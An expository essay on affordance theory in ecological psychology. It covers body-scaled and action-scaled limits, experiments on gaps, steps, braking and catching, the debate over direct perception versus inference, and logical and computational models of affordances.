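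The horizon ratio is a reliable guide to size only if the ground is level, the object rests on it, and the observer stands on the same surface at her usual eye height. If she climbs onto a platform 160 cm high, her eyes are 320 cm above the ground. A post 160 cm tall then reaches halfway to the horizon, and if she still counts in units of her standing eye height, she will take it to be 80 cm tall. Objects that hang in the air cause the opposite error. When she is back on the ground, a sign with its lower edge 80 cm up lines up with a point on the ground twice as far away as the sign, so treating that edge as its base would double its apparent width.

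Inferring shoulder width from eye height also requires an assumption, because people of the same height can have different builds. Someone who puts on a bulky backpack has the same eye height but needs a wider gap. Warren accepts that the observer must then recalibrate by learning a new critical value for the same optical variable. The light specifies the gap's width in eye heights, but the observer has to learn from experience how many eye heights wide a gap must be for their body to fit through.

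### Blocks under the feet

In 1987 Leonard Mark separated eye height from climbing ability by fixing blocks 10 cm high under people's feet. He asked them to judge the highest surface they could sit on and the highest step they could climb. The blocks raise the limit for sitting by 10 cm, because they make the lower legs longer, but they don't change the limit for climbing. In Warren's formula, the blocks add 10 cm to L because the hip is higher and 10 cm to K because the raised foot hangs lower, and these changes cancel out.

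Someone who kept using her old eye-height ratios would get both limits wrong. If her eyes are normally 160 cm above the floor, and she can sit on a seat up to 80 cm high and climb a step up to 72 cm high, her limits are 0.5 and 0.45 of her eye height. On the blocks her eyes are at 170 cm, so the same ratios give 85 cm for the seat, which is 5 cm too low, and 76.5 cm for the step, which is 4.5 cm too high.

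Mark's participants initially made errors in these directions, but their judgements improved over the session even though they had no chance to practise sitting or climbing with the blocks on. The early errors support the idea that people scale surfaces by eye height. The improvement shows that people can adjust this scaling using what they pick up from standing and moving about. A program with a fixed critical ratio would have kept making the initial errors.

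### Bees and electric fish

A flying animal has no fixed eye height, but it may still need to know whether it will fit through a gap. Warren describes experiments in which Sridhar Ravi and colleagues had bumblebees of different sizes fly through openings of different widths. A bumblebee's body is half as long as its wingspan, so a bee can get through a narrow gap by flying sideways. Large bees began to turn at wider gaps than small ones, but all of them began when the gap was about twice their wingspan. They touched the edges more often when the gap was narrower than that.

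Bees also swing from side to side in front of a narrow gap. As the gap shrinks from about two wingspans to less than one, the average number of swings rises from two to ten, and the inspection time from under one second to four. Ravi and Warren proposed that these movements provide the missing unit of length. A hovering animal that rolls its body by a small angle ρ, in radians, accelerates sideways at gρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it starts from rest, its sideways speed after time t is gρt. A roll of 0.1 radians held for a tenth of a second produces a speed of about 10 cm per second. If an edge straight ahead then sweeps across the bee's view at one radian per second, the edge must be about 10 cm away. The distance and direction of both edges determine the width of the gap by trigonometry.

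The bees' behaviour fits this proposal but does not prove it. Bees inspect narrow gaps for longer, and hairs on an insect's neck detect the angle between its head and body. However, nobody has varied only the roll angle, in the way that Warren and Whang varied only the floor. The proposal also assumes still air, because a gust would move the bee sideways without any roll.

The African fish *Gnathonemus petersii* shows how specification depends on surroundings. It surrounds itself with a weak electric field, and nearby objects cast electrical "shadows" on its skin. Gerhard von der Emde's group found that the steepness of a shadow's edge divided by the shadow's peak strength indicates distance for most objects, regardless of their size or material. Metal spheres are an exception. A sphere 3 cm away produces the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away, and trained fish misjudged the distance of spheres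 by that 1.5 cm. The fish can still rely on the ratio because perfect metal spheres are rare in African rivers. Gibson's glass door is a similar exception, but people now encounter glass doors often.

### Time to contact

The horizon ratio can be read from a still picture, but other optical variables, like the disappearing texture in Kaplan's film, exist only when the image changes. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee described one such variable, tau, which gives the time until an approaching object arrives. An object of width s at distance Z fills a visual angle θ of about s/Z if the angle is small. If the object approaches at a constant speed V, the angle grows at the rate sV/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the size and leaves Z/V, the time to contact. So an object whose visual angle is 2 degrees and growing by 1 degree a second will arrive in 2 seconds, whether it is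 a lorry 2.1 m wide, 60 m away and approaching at 30 m per second or a toy 7 cm wide, 2 m away and approaching at 1 m per second.

Tau is accurate only if the object's speed is constant, and falling objects accelerate. If a ball falls from rest for one second onto someone looking up, it drops 4.9 m. After half a second it has 3.7 m left to fall and is moving at 4.9 m per second, so tau is 0.75 seconds, but the ball arrives in half a second. Tau also assumes that the object isn't changing size. If someone inflates a balloon on the far side of a room, it yields a value of tau although it isn't approaching. If an object is going to pass to one side, tau gives roughly the time until it draws level with the observer, so she needs other information to know whether it will hit her.

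### Crossing a street and stopping a car

Tau describes only the car's approach, so to find out whether a road is crossable, we have to compare the time until the car arrives with the time the pedestrian needs to cross. Şahin and colleagues single out a 1996 study by Raoul Oudejans and colleagues on the critical time gap for crossing a street because it showed that a person's movement matters as well as her dimensions. A woman who walks at 1.5 m per second needs 4 seconds to cross a 6 m road if she is already walking when she reaches the kerb. If she is standing still, getting up to speed might take another half second. A gap of 4.2 seconds therefore affords crossing if she is already walking but not if she starts from a standstill.

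Brett Fajen analysed braking in a similar way. A car moving at speed V needs a constant deceleration of V²/2Z to stop within distance Z. Since tau is Z/V, the required deceleration equals V divided by twice tau. A driver who can see her speed from the flow of the ground therefore needs only tau, which she can get from the growth of the obstacle's image. At 20 m/s and 50 m from a stationary lorry, tau is 2.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 4 m/s². Brakes that can deliver 8 m/s² will stop the car in time, but if a wet road limits them to 3 m/s², the driver can't stop before the lorry.

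Lee had suggested that drivers control braking through the rate at which tau changes. If a car brakes at exactly the required constant deceleration, tau falls by half a second every second, and a driver could adjust the pedal to keep it falling at that rate. This rule does not depend on how strong the brakes are. Fajen argued that a driver must know whether she can still stop, and that she can brake in many ways as long as the required deceleration stays below the maximum, which puts the boundary where the ratio of the two is 1. People have to learn the maximum by using the brakes, and Fajen found that they recalibrated when the brakes of a simulated car became stronger or weaker.

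Researchers call limits like these action-scaled, because they depend on what an animal can do as well as on its size. Action-scaled limits overlap with body-scaled ones. Warren's stair formula contains only lengths, but it describes how far a leg can bend, so a stiff hip would lower the limit.

### From boundaries to curves

Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, object to using a boundary to divide steps or gaps into possible and impossible ones, because people don't perform the same action identically every time. They also point out that experimenters have located the boundary in incompatible ways. Some use a person's best performance, such as the narrowest doorway she ever gets through, while others use the width at which she succeeds on 50, 67 or 75 per cent of attempts. Best performance is an especially poor standard for comparing people, because an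 erratic person's best attempt is further from her average than a consistent person's.

Their alternative is to measure the proportion of successes at many widths and fit a curve. They illustrate it with a narrow-shouldered woman and a broad-shouldered man walking through openings without turning. Each curve is a cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Its two parameters are the width at which the person succeeds half the time, 46.6 cm for the woman and 55.2 cm for the man, and the spread, 0.7 cm for her and 1.4 cm for him. If the spread is a standard deviation, she succeeds about 84 per cent of the time at 47.3 cm and about 98 per cent at 48 cm. He reaches 98 per cent at 58 cm.

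A sharp boundary is then the special case in which the spread is close to zero. Measuring the spread for a given action requires many trials close to the threshold. If someone's true chance of success at a certain width is 20 per cent, two attempts can only give an estimate of 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

Franchak and Adolph also fitted these curves to data from 178 infants aged 10 to 18 months who had walked down slopes. Walking experience accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how steep a slope the infants could manage, and age for 41 per cent. But the spread of the curves did not shrink with experience, so a slope 8 degrees steeper was as much of an extra challenge to a practised infant as to a beginner.

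Whether to act depends on how bad failure would be as well as on the chance of success. Suppose getting past an obstacle gains 1 unit and failing loses C units. On average, an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than C/(1 + C). If the worst outcome is getting stuck in a doorway, C might be 0.5, and the chance has to be above one in three. If the worst outcome is falling off a ledge, C might be 9, and the chance has to be above 90 per cent. Infants of 17 months, students and adults over 65 did all take fewer risks on ledges than in doorways. A yes-or-no answer to "can I get through?" may therefore combine an estimate of the odds with an attitude to failure, and the two are easy to confuse in an experiment that records only the answer.

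Instructions and wishful thinking can also shift people's judgments of what they can do. When Fajen and colleagues asked people which fly balls they could catch, their answers matched the best catches they were capable of rather than the ones they made half the time. By the 50 per cent standard, they overestimated themselves.

### Whether a ratio is too crude

Şahin and colleagues call dividing one length by another a "crude simplification" of the relation between animal and environment, but concede that it seemed sufficient for the actions in these experiments. They also criticize the experiments as too similar, since nearly all of them use such a ratio and a yes-or-no judgment of whether the action can be done.

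The first complaint is partly right. A single ratio implies that the limit grows in strict proportion to one body measurement, but doorways don't quite work like that. A walker needs room for her shoulders and her sway, and two people with equally wide shoulders may sway by different amounts. Franchak and Adolph report that people's judgements of doorways follow what they can actually do more closely than they follow shoulder width. An experimenter who plots everything in shoulder widths from the start could miss this. Franchak and Adolph recommend measuring in centimetres or degrees first, then working out which features of the body explain the results.

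The right body measurement can also depend on how someone moves. Franchak and Adolph followed a pregnant woman who squeezed sideways through doorways. Her hip width stayed the same for weeks, while the narrowest doorway she could fit through widened as her torso deepened. That minimum width shrank again after the birth. Torso depth did not give the exact limit either, because her body compressed enough to fit through openings narrower than her torso was deep.

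But the complaint doesn't apply to ratios in general. Warren took his method from engineers, who describe the flow of water with the Reynolds number. This unitless number combines the fluid's density, speed and viscosity with the size of the channel, and indicates whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent in both narrow tubes and wide pipes. Required deceleration divided by maximum deceleration is also a unitless ratio, and it combines speed, distance and brake strength. Several such ratios can be combined in one probability curve, for instance when both the steepness and the slipperiness of a slope affect whether an infant stays upright. A formal description can therefore be much richer than step height divided by leg length and still apply to bodies of different sizes.

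This method cannot determine which quantities to measure. An experimenter has to know that friction matters before including it in a ratio, and some changes are hard to express as a ratio at all. Seifert and colleagues describe beginners who practised one route on a climbing wall for 13 sessions and then tried three altered versions of it. Their skill carried over to the route with holds further apart, a change that a ratio of distance to reach would capture. It did not carry over when the experimenters turned the holds by 90 degrees or replaced them with holds of another shape, which required a different grip and posture.

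## Whether perceiving an affordance needs inference or symbols

Climbers who get better at a route may be learning about holds and applying that knowledge to what they see, or they may be growing sensitive to patterns in the light that they used to miss. Most cognitive scientists attribute the improvement mainly to knowledge and inference from it, while ecological psychologists attribute it mainly to sensitivity. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (2025) still describes animals as detecting patterns "without requiring inferential computation or representational reconstruction".

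### The argument for direct perception

The ecological argument has three steps:

1. In an animal's normal surroundings, a certain pattern in the light, or in some other stimulation, occurs only when a certain affordance is present. The pattern specifies the affordance.
2. Through evolution, growth and practice, the animal's perceptual systems become attuned to that pattern.
3. An animal that responds to the pattern is therefore responding to the affordance, with no need for inference.

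Catching a fly ball in baseball illustrates the idea. Suppose the ball's horizontal speed is v, it stays in the air for T seconds, and air resistance is negligible. After t seconds its height is (g/2)t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is v(T − t). If a fielder is standing at the landing place, the tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by the distance:

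tan α = gt / 2v

T has cancelled out, so the tangent rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind her, and if the rise slows down, it will land in front. She can therefore run backwards or forwards until the rise is steady, without working out where the ball will land. *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient* (de Llanza Varona and Martínez, 2024) contrasts this kind of strategy with solving a physics problem in the head.

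Warren supports the second step with a student project in which Michael Kalish trained a small neural network to catch a ball. Kalish varied how closely the network's visual input correlated with where the ball arrived. The network learned faster once the correlation passed 0.90, and much faster once it passed 0.95. A pattern that specifies something is evidently easy to learn from, but someone who thinks perceiving requires inference would expect that too.

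Ecological psychologists also argue that knowledge cannot begin with inference. If stimulation is ambiguous, a perceiver needs prior knowledge to interpret it, and she can't have acquired that knowledge by perceiving. Shaw and colleagues extend the argument to evolution. If an animal inherits its knowledge, some ancestor's reasoning must already have fitted its environment, and we must again explain how it came to fit.

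The extension is unconvincing. A mutation could make an animal treat light as coming from above, and the bias would spread if it helped, although no ancestor knew anything about light. Warren himself describes a similar case in the larva of a water beetle. Its prey floats at the surface, so a circuit that steers the larva towards light also steers it towards food. He calls the direction of the light a constraint under which the circuit evolved, but his opponents could just as accurately call it an assumption built into the circuit.

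### Pickup and resonance

Gibson described perception without inference as "pickup" and "resonance". He meant pickup to replace a sequence in which the senses encode a stimulus, memory supplies a match and the mind interprets the result. Resonance was a metaphor for how pickup happens. A radio's tuning circuit responds strongly to one frequency because of its electrical properties, without comparing the incoming waves with a stored list of stations.

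In 1977 the psychologist Sverker Runeson compared perceptual systems to the polar planimeter, an instrument that measures areas on maps. It has two hinged arms, one of which carries a pointer and a small wheel. The user traces the outline of a lake with the pointer. The wheel rolls when its arm moves sideways and skids when the arm moves lengthways. Once the pointer returns to its starting point, the lake's area on the map is the length of that arm times the net distance the wheel has rolled. For example, a 20 cm arm and 5 cm of net rolling give 100 square centimetres. The instrument never measures the lake's length or width, and Runeson suggested that perceptual systems might likewise register a complex property without first measuring simple ones.

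Geometry explains why the planimeter works, but Gibson had no comparable explanation of how eyes and brains resonate. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, described the resonance metaphor as little more than "whistling in the dark". The complaint is fair, and Vicente Raja tried to answer it in 2018 by proposing that a nervous system resonates to a variable, such as tau, when that variable appears in the equations for both the animal's behaviour and its neural activity. Researchers can look for resonance in this sense, but if they found it, they would still have to explain how the cells extract the variable from the light.

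### Whether detecting an invariant is a computation

In *Against Direct Perception*, Ullman (1980) took Gibson to deny that perception involves any computation. He tested the idea on the perception of shape from motion. If someone films dots on a turning glass cylinder, each frame looks like a random scatter, but the film looks like a cylinder. Ullman had proved that three views of four points from far away fix the points' arrangement in depth, apart from a mirror reversal, if the points move rigidly and do not all lie in one plane. So motion carries the information, much as Gibson had said. But a visual system still has to match the dots between views and find a rigid arrangement that fits them all, and Ullman wanted a theory of those operations.

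The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar objection in 1982. He thought detecting an invariant was an information-processing problem, and that Gibson had vastly underrated its difficulty. Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain such a process: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and which hardware carries it out. The horizon ratio belongs to the first level, because it does not explain how a brain finds the horizon in a cluttered scene.

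Gibson's defenders replied that Ullman had misread the word "direct". Gibson had explained it with the difference between seeing Niagara Falls and seeing a picture of it. He meant that an observer at the falls sees the waterfall itself, rather than a picture on her retina or in her mind. The process of seeing it could still have parts. On this reading, Ullman and Marr were asking for a mechanism that Gibson had left out, and supplying one would not necessarily refute him.

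Marr's account of the housefly narrows the disagreement further. When the fly chases another fly, it steers by the target's angle in its visual field and by how fast that angle changes. If the visual field expands quickly enough, the fly lands. Marr called this information processing, but he thought it extremely unlikely that the fly represents the surfaces around it. He thought human vision goes much further and recovers the shapes of things.

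*A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2022) restates Gibson's ideas about optics mathematically and uses them in an algorithm to pick out and track objects. One of its two sources of information is the border where new texture comes into view as the viewpoint shifts, the kind of change Kaplan filmed. The paper concludes that optic arrays contain complete information about objects as separate, lasting things. If so, a computer can still need an algorithm to find the objects that a scene specifies.

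### Shoes and Leonardos

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection was that Gibson had put no limit on what counts as an invariant, which made explanations so easy to produce that they told us nothing. All shoes share the property of being a shoe, so we could "explain" how people recognise shoes by saying that they pick up this property. We could likewise "explain" how the art historian Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking at it, by saying that he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

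Gibson therefore needed to restrict which properties can be perceived directly, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the best candidate was to admit only properties that figure in laws. Suppose, in their example, that a grandmother's favourite metal is gold. There are laws about gold but none about her favourite metal, because gold would behave the same way if her taste changed. Occluding edges pass this test, since laws of optics connect them with patterns in the light. Affordances usually fail it. Apples, oysters and bread are all edible, but no law describes how edible things as such structure light. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people detect colour, shape and texture, and infer from these that something is edible.

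Fodor and Pylyshyn also proposed testing what a perceiver detects by breaking the correlation between two things and seeing which one matters. People see an object when a hologram reproduces the light from one, but they see nothing when a real object is in the dark. So visual systems detect properties of the light, and some process must lead from these to a belief about the object. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that inference was the only such process anyone had proposed.

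The hologram shows that perception depends on light, which Gibson never denied, but it doesn't show that the perceiver reasons from facts about light. The planimeter's reading likewise depends on its wheel, but the wheel's rolling causes the reading and isn't a premise from which the instrument infers it. A process can have intermediate steps without being an inference, so Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a further argument that the steps in perception are inferential.

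*Imagination, ecologized and enacted* (2024) quotes Gibson as saying that information about something "means only specificity to something". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a correlation between light and an object is of no use to an animal unless the animal takes the light as a sign of the object, which requires a mental representation. A bird that flies into a window may receive the same light as a person who stops in time, but the person, they said, knows more about windows.

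*An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* (2020) answers that a pattern becomes informative when an animal can detect and use it. It doesn't have to carry a meaning the way a word does. Ultraviolet patterns, for example, can inform honeybees but not people, because their eyes differ. The bird and the person are harder to explain this way, because if the light and their sensitivity to it were the same, the difference would have to lie in what each does with it. An ecological psychologist could say that people have learned to look for frames and reflections. Whether we should call that learning "knowledge" or "attunement" depends partly on what else it lets the person do, such as warn a guest about a window in another room.

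### Laws for sharks

Turvey, Shaw, Reed and Mace replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn in the same year. They accepted that direct perception needs laws but denied that these laws must hold everywhere in the universe. One of their examples was a shark hunting a flatfish buried in sand. The living fish produces a weak electric field that the shark can sense through the seawater. They argued that, in that environment, such fields lawfully accompany something the shark can eat. This law connects the field with an affordance. Requiring such a law rules out empty explanations, such as saying that people recognize a Leonardo by directly perceiving that it is one, because nobody has proposed a law for Leonardos.

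This sets a real limit if we can describe the environment independently. If "the shark's niche" just meant all the places where the field indicates food, the law would be true by definition. Biologists could avoid that by describing the niche by its salinity, depth and species, and then check whether the law holds.

The shark example also raises the question of whether perception can be mistaken. The biologist Adrianus Kalmijn had shown that sharks will attack buried electrodes that imitate a fish's field. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that such a shark wrongly infers the presence of food. Turvey and colleagues held that it correctly detects the field, in a situation where the experimenter has suspended the conditions of the law. Shaw and colleagues went further, saying that perception, being "a state of affairs", is neither true nor false. Fodor and Pylyshyn called an earlier version of this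 proposal "suicidal". Favela and Chemero argue that an animal's continuing engagement with its surroundings dissolves the problem of illusion. But although the shark will soon discover that the electrodes aren't food, that discovery corrects a mistake in its first response.

The two sides disagreed partly about which cases a theory of perception should start from. Fodor and Pylyshyn started with judgements, such as that a thing is a shoe. Turvey and his co-authors started with activities, such as sitting at a desk and keeping the head, arm and pen in position while writing. The writer constantly adjusts her posture to what she sees and feels, mostly without forming any judgement she could put into words. A theory could correctly explain how she does this and still be wrong about how people judge that something is a shoe.

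### Painting the postboxes green

Gibson wanted to cover both kinds of case, since he said that a postbox affords mailing letters. After Irish independence, the new state painted its red British postboxes green. The boxes still took letters, but the government had changed the colour by which people recognised them. No law of optics, even one restricted to a niche, connects either colour with the collection of mail.

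One ecological response is to require less than a lawful link between a pattern and an affordance. As de Llanza Varona and Martínez explain, Chemero allows a pattern to carry information if it makes an affordance highly probable. A green pillar with a slot makes a postal service highly probable in Dublin, and someone who grows up there could become attuned to it. This change lets the theory include conventional affordances, but the pattern no longer guarantees the affordance, as it did under specification, because a disused postbox would look just like a working one.

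Learning from words is harder to accommodate. An English visitor who reads in a guidebook that Irish postboxes are green can post a letter on her first morning. She has had no practice with green postboxes, so she relies on what she remembers from the guidebook. She could use the same memory at home to tell a friend what to look for, so it is a representation by any ordinary standard. Gibson could accept this, because he treated knowledge acquired through descriptions as indirect. But then people first perceive at least some affordances with the help of symbols.

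Joel Norman (2002), not the design writer Donald Norman, tries to reconcile the two theories by dividing the work of vision between two pathways in the brain. He describes the dorsal pathway, which runs from the visual cortex towards the top of the head and helps guide movement, as "picking up" information. He describes the ventral pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and helps recognise objects, as "perceiving". On this division, stepping over a kerb would rely mainly on pickup, and finding a postbox mainly on recognition. Norman adds that both pathways can carry out many perceptual activities and often work together, so we cannot sort affordances neatly between them.

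### Affordances moved into the head

In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, claimed that affordances are internal symbols. On their account, a person looking at a scene encodes it in functional terms, such as "a way through", and the affordance corresponds to the symbol in memory for that encoding. They applied the same analysis to Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game about a penguin and some bees. Pengi tracked things like "the bee I am chasing" instead of keeping a record of each bee under its own name. Agre and Chapman presented this as an alternative to a conventional model of the world, but Vera and Simon considered these internal states symbols too, because they denoted bees and led to actions.

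Critics of Vera and Simon replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. James Greeno and Joyce Moore wanted to reserve "symbol" for structures that somebody interprets as standing for something. William Clancey argued that Vera and Simon had confused a scientist's description of behaviour with a mechanism in the brain. A simpler objection to their claim about affordances is that a staircase remains climbable when the woman in front of it shuts her eyes, so its climbability can't be her encoding of it. At most, Vera and Simon described how she perceives the affordance. Their definition of a symbol is also so broad that it risks being empty, as Fodor and Pylyshyn found "invariant" to be. If any internal state that tracks something and leads to action is a symbol, then the bend in a thermostat's metal strip is a symbol of the room's temperature.

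Experimental psychologists soon used the word "affordance" for internal states as well. In 1998 Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed people photographs of household objects, such as frying pans, and asked them to press a key with one hand if the object was upright and with the other if it was upside down. The handle's side was irrelevant to the question, but people answered faster when it matched the hand they had to use. This advantage disappeared when they answered with two fingers of one hand. In another experiment, people answered by twisting the wrist, and were faster when the twist matched the one needed to grasp the object.

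Tucker and Ellis concluded that seeing an object prepares parts of the action of grasping it, even when the viewer doesn't intend to pick it up. They later called these preparations "micro-affordances" and located them in the viewer's nervous system. *On the Evolution of a Radical Concept* includes their work in its history of the term "affordance", but a micro-affordance is closer to a response to an affordance in Gibson's sense than to an affordance itself.

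The experiments also have a rival explanation. People press a left key faster when a stimulus appears on the left, even if its position doesn't matter, which psychologists call the Simon effect after J. Richard Simon. A handle sticking out to the left might speed up a left key press just because it is on the left. In 2002 John Phillips and Robert Ward asked people to cross their hands, so that the left hand pressed the right key. The advantage depended on the side of the key, not on which hand pressed it. They also found an advantage when people responded with their feet, which people don't use to grasp a frying pan. In 2010 Dongbin Cho and Robert Proctor found the effect with two fingers of the same hand, where Tucker and Ellis had found none.

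In the same year, Daniel Bub and Michael Masson had people respond to the colour of a pictured object, such as a beer mug, either by pressing a key or by making a real reach and grasp. The direction of the handle affected how quickly people began to reach and grasp, but did not affect their key presses. Seeing a handle may therefore prepare the hand when a person is already set to grasp something. Handle effects on key presses are weak evidence of this preparation, because the handle's position alone could explain them.

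### Networks that learn to copy their input

If perceivers become attuned to information without prior knowledge, we should be able to build something that does so. *Debt-free intelligence* (Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, 2022) proposes autoencoders as an example. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. Many autoencoders have a middle layer narrower than the input, which prevents them from simply copying the input through. For example, if a set of 100-pixel images always shows one vertical bar in any of ten columns, only the bar's position varies, so a suitable network could compress each image into a single number and rebuild all 100 pixels from it. During training, the network adjusts its connections to reduce the difference between input and output, and nobody has to label the images.

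They argue against the view that the brain decodes messages from the world. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a message with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so if the receiver expects one of eight equally likely messages, the message carries three bits. The receiver must already know the possible messages and the code, as a telegraphist must know that one dot in Morse code means E. A theorist who puts such a receiver into a theory of the mind takes out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a "loan of intelligence", and must still explain where the receiver's knowledge comes from.

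An autoencoder seems to need no prior knowledge, because it finds the regularities in its input by itself. Davies-Barton and colleagues find that designers do build in some assumptions. For example, designers assume that small changes in the input should go with small changes in the code, and a common type called a variational autoencoder starts with assumptions about probabilities. Davies-Barton and colleagues argue that these are settings that affect how the network learns, not beliefs that it uses. They conclude that autoencoders are better understood as becoming attuned to structure in their input, in Gibson's sense, than as decoding messages.

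The distinction between settings and beliefs is reasonable and also fits Warren's beetle larva. But the autoencoder example supports the ecological view less than they suggest. When an autoencoder is trained on photographs of stairs, the pattern of the carpet can be as useful to preserve as the height of the steps, since both help it reconstruct the picture. It has no legs that would make step height matter more. It may become attuned to regularities in images, but attunement to affordances would need training that depends on what some body can do.

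The autoencoder's narrow layer is a problem for anyone who wants to explain perception without representations. The second half of the network can produce an image from a code in this layer with no photograph present. In some autoencoders, it can produce images of scenes that were never in the training set. The code is a representation because the network can use it when the scene is absent. Because the network runs on an ordinary computer, an algorithm also produces its attunement.

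### Disputes about the word and disputes about the facts

Much of the argument over "computation" depends on how broadly people use the word. In a broad sense, a process computes if it reliably turns inputs into the outputs that some mathematical function assigns to them. The planimeter computes areas in this sense, and a fielder's visual system computes whether the tangent is rising steadily. Gibsonians usually reject computation in a narrower sense. *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* (2018) describes this narrower sense as a chain in which an agent encodes raw data, processes them in stages into a percept, and passes the percept to a controller that chooses an action. Gibson could reject this chain and still accept that a fielder's brain computes in the broad sense. A program that recognises climbable steps needs to compute only in the broad sense.

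Experiments can test whether fielders predict where a ball will land or continuously adjust their running. If they worked out the landing place in advance, they could run straight there and wait. In 1996 Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes reported that fielders instead ran at speeds that kept the tangent rising at a nearly steady rate, and reached the right place at about the moment the ball did. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and Warren changed the flight of virtual balls in mid-air, and again the running fitted the optical rule better than prediction. These results favour the ecological account of catching, but they do not establish whether people judge a ball catchable in the same way before they start to run.

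Other experiments show that people can act on what they no longer see. In 1992 Jack Loomis and colleagues let people look at a target on the ground, then blindfolded them and asked them to walk to it. People walked to targets up to about 12 m away without systematic error, so some internal state must have guided them in place of light. An ecological psychologist can accept this and still maintain that people walking with their eyes open rely on light instead. So the experiment shows that people have such states, but not how often they use them.

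How much processing it takes to perceive an affordance may depend on how the senses combine, which is also an empirical matter. De Llanza Varona and Martínez consider cases like a stairway lamp with a switch at each end, lit when exactly one switch is up. If both positions of each switch are equally likely, knowing one switch gives no information about the lamp, while knowing both gives one full bit. Suppose an affordance depended in this way on what an animal sees and what it hears. If the eye and ear each passed on only the information that their own signals carried about the affordance, they would pass on nothing. They would have to send details of the light and the sound to a further process that combined them. Thomas Stoffregen and Benoît Bardy hold instead that animals detect patterns extending across all the senses at once. To choose between these accounts, researchers would have to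 find out where in the nervous system the signals meet and how many real affordances resemble the lamp.

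## Logical and mathematical models of the affordance relation

Most formal models of affordances leave aside perception and the nervous system. They start from a relation between an animal and an object, and give rules for inferring what follows from it. The definitions of Turvey, Stoffregen and Chemero offer few such rules. Chemero's formula, for instance, can express that some stairs afford climbing to a woman, but it has no rule for concluding that she can therefore reach the second floor.

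### Duals and conditions

In 1981 Robert Shaw and Turvey modelled an animal and its environment as a "coalition", a single system with two complementary sides. They related the sides by duality, an idea from projective geometry, where a true statement about points and lines in a plane stays true if we swap the two words. For example, "any two points lie on one line" becomes "any two lines meet at one point". Shaw and Turvey treated affordances and effectivities as duals in a similar sense. With Warren's limit of 0.88 of leg length, the dual of "a 66 cm step is climbable with legs of 75 cm or more" is "75 cm legs can climb steps of 66 cm or less". Mathematicians have proved that the swap preserves truth in geometry, but for animals and environments this is an assumption. The 0.88 also still has to come from an experiment or a model of the leg.

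In 1994, James Greeno used situation theory to describe affordances. This branch of logic describes regularities, called constraints, between types of situation. One constraint might be that a person who walks up a flight of stairs ends up on the floor above. This holds only under certain conditions. Greeno counted the conditions in the environment, such as low and firm steps, as affordances, and those in the person, such as strong and flexible legs, as abilities. If all the conditions hold and she walks up, we can infer that she arrives. If she walks up but doesn't arrive, we can infer that some condition failed, but not which one.

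Lenarcic (2011), in *Formalizing Affordances in Situation Theory*, applied the same logic to computing. He complained that computers usually describe a scene only with "numbers representing dimensions and colours" and leave out what a particular agent could do there. Situation theory can represent such facts, but someone has to write down the conditions.

### A way out of the building

Mark Steedman, in *Formalizing Affordance* (2002), treats affordances as actions with preconditions and effects. His notation descends from STRIPS, a planning program of 1971 that kept a list of facts and updated it after each action. In his example there are two places, inside and outside, with a door between them. The rules are simple:

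- Pushing a shut door opens it, and pushing an open door shuts it.
- Going through the door takes you from inside to outside, or back again.
- You can push any door, but you can go through a door only if it is open.

Suppose you are inside and the door is shut. A program can find a way out by working backwards from the goal. Going through the door would put you outside, but the door has to be open first. Pushing it would open it, and nothing prevents you from pushing it. So the plan is to push the door and then go through. With one door there are only four situations, since you are inside or outside and the door is open or shut, so a program can easily check them all. With 20 doors between the same two places, there are about two million.

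A planner must also track what an action leaves unchanged, which researchers in artificial intelligence call the frame problem. In ordinary logic a fact stays true once established, so a door that has been pushed open would be both shut and open. If each action instead produced a new situation, the programmer would have to add that pushing a door doesn't move the person, change the colour of the walls, and so on. Steedman avoids both problems with linear implication, a kind of "if... then" that uses up the facts it starts from. Pushing the door deletes "the door is shut", adds "the door is open" and leaves every other fact unchanged.

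The affordances of a door are then a set with two members, pushing and going through. Steedman calls his rules "a pretty good representation of what my cat knows" about doors. He suspects, however, that animals plan by starting from the objects in front of them and looking for what these make possible, rather than by working backwards from a goal. He bases this on the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's finding that a chimpanzee used to reaching for things with a stick would not fetch one from the next room, even if it had recently explored that room. In *Plans, Affordances, and Combinatory Grammar* he argues that human language developed from the same planning apparatus, because his theory of grammar combines words using the same two operations that his planner applies to actions and objects.

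Steedman's rules contain no measurement of the body, and he points out that they don't take the size of the cat's head into account. For a person, we could easily add the precondition that the doorway is at least 1.16 times as wide as her shoulders, the ratio at which Warren and Whang's observers judged a gap passable. The curves that Franchak and Adolph measured are harder to accommodate, because a precondition either holds or fails. Langley, Sridharan and Meadows (2018) note that many affordances are matters of degree and that their conditions combine qualitative and numerical elements.

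In *The Formalities of Affordance* (2010), Antony Galton restates the door rules and asks how the physical layout of surfaces determines what they afford, and how far traditional logic can explain this by starting from such low-level features. Steedman's planner, by contrast, is given the fact that the door is open, though establishing that fact may take most of the effort for a robot with a camera.

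### Turing's clerk

Wells (2002), in *Gibson's Affordances and Turing's Theory of Computation*, used the Turing machine to model affordances. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. It scans one square at a time. Alan Turing, who described these machines in 1936, called the pairing of the machine's current state with the scanned symbol its "configuration". The configuration determines the machine's next move, which may be to write a symbol, shift along the tape or change state. Wells proposed that an affordance is a configuration in which the animal contributes the internal state and the environment contributes the scanned symbol.

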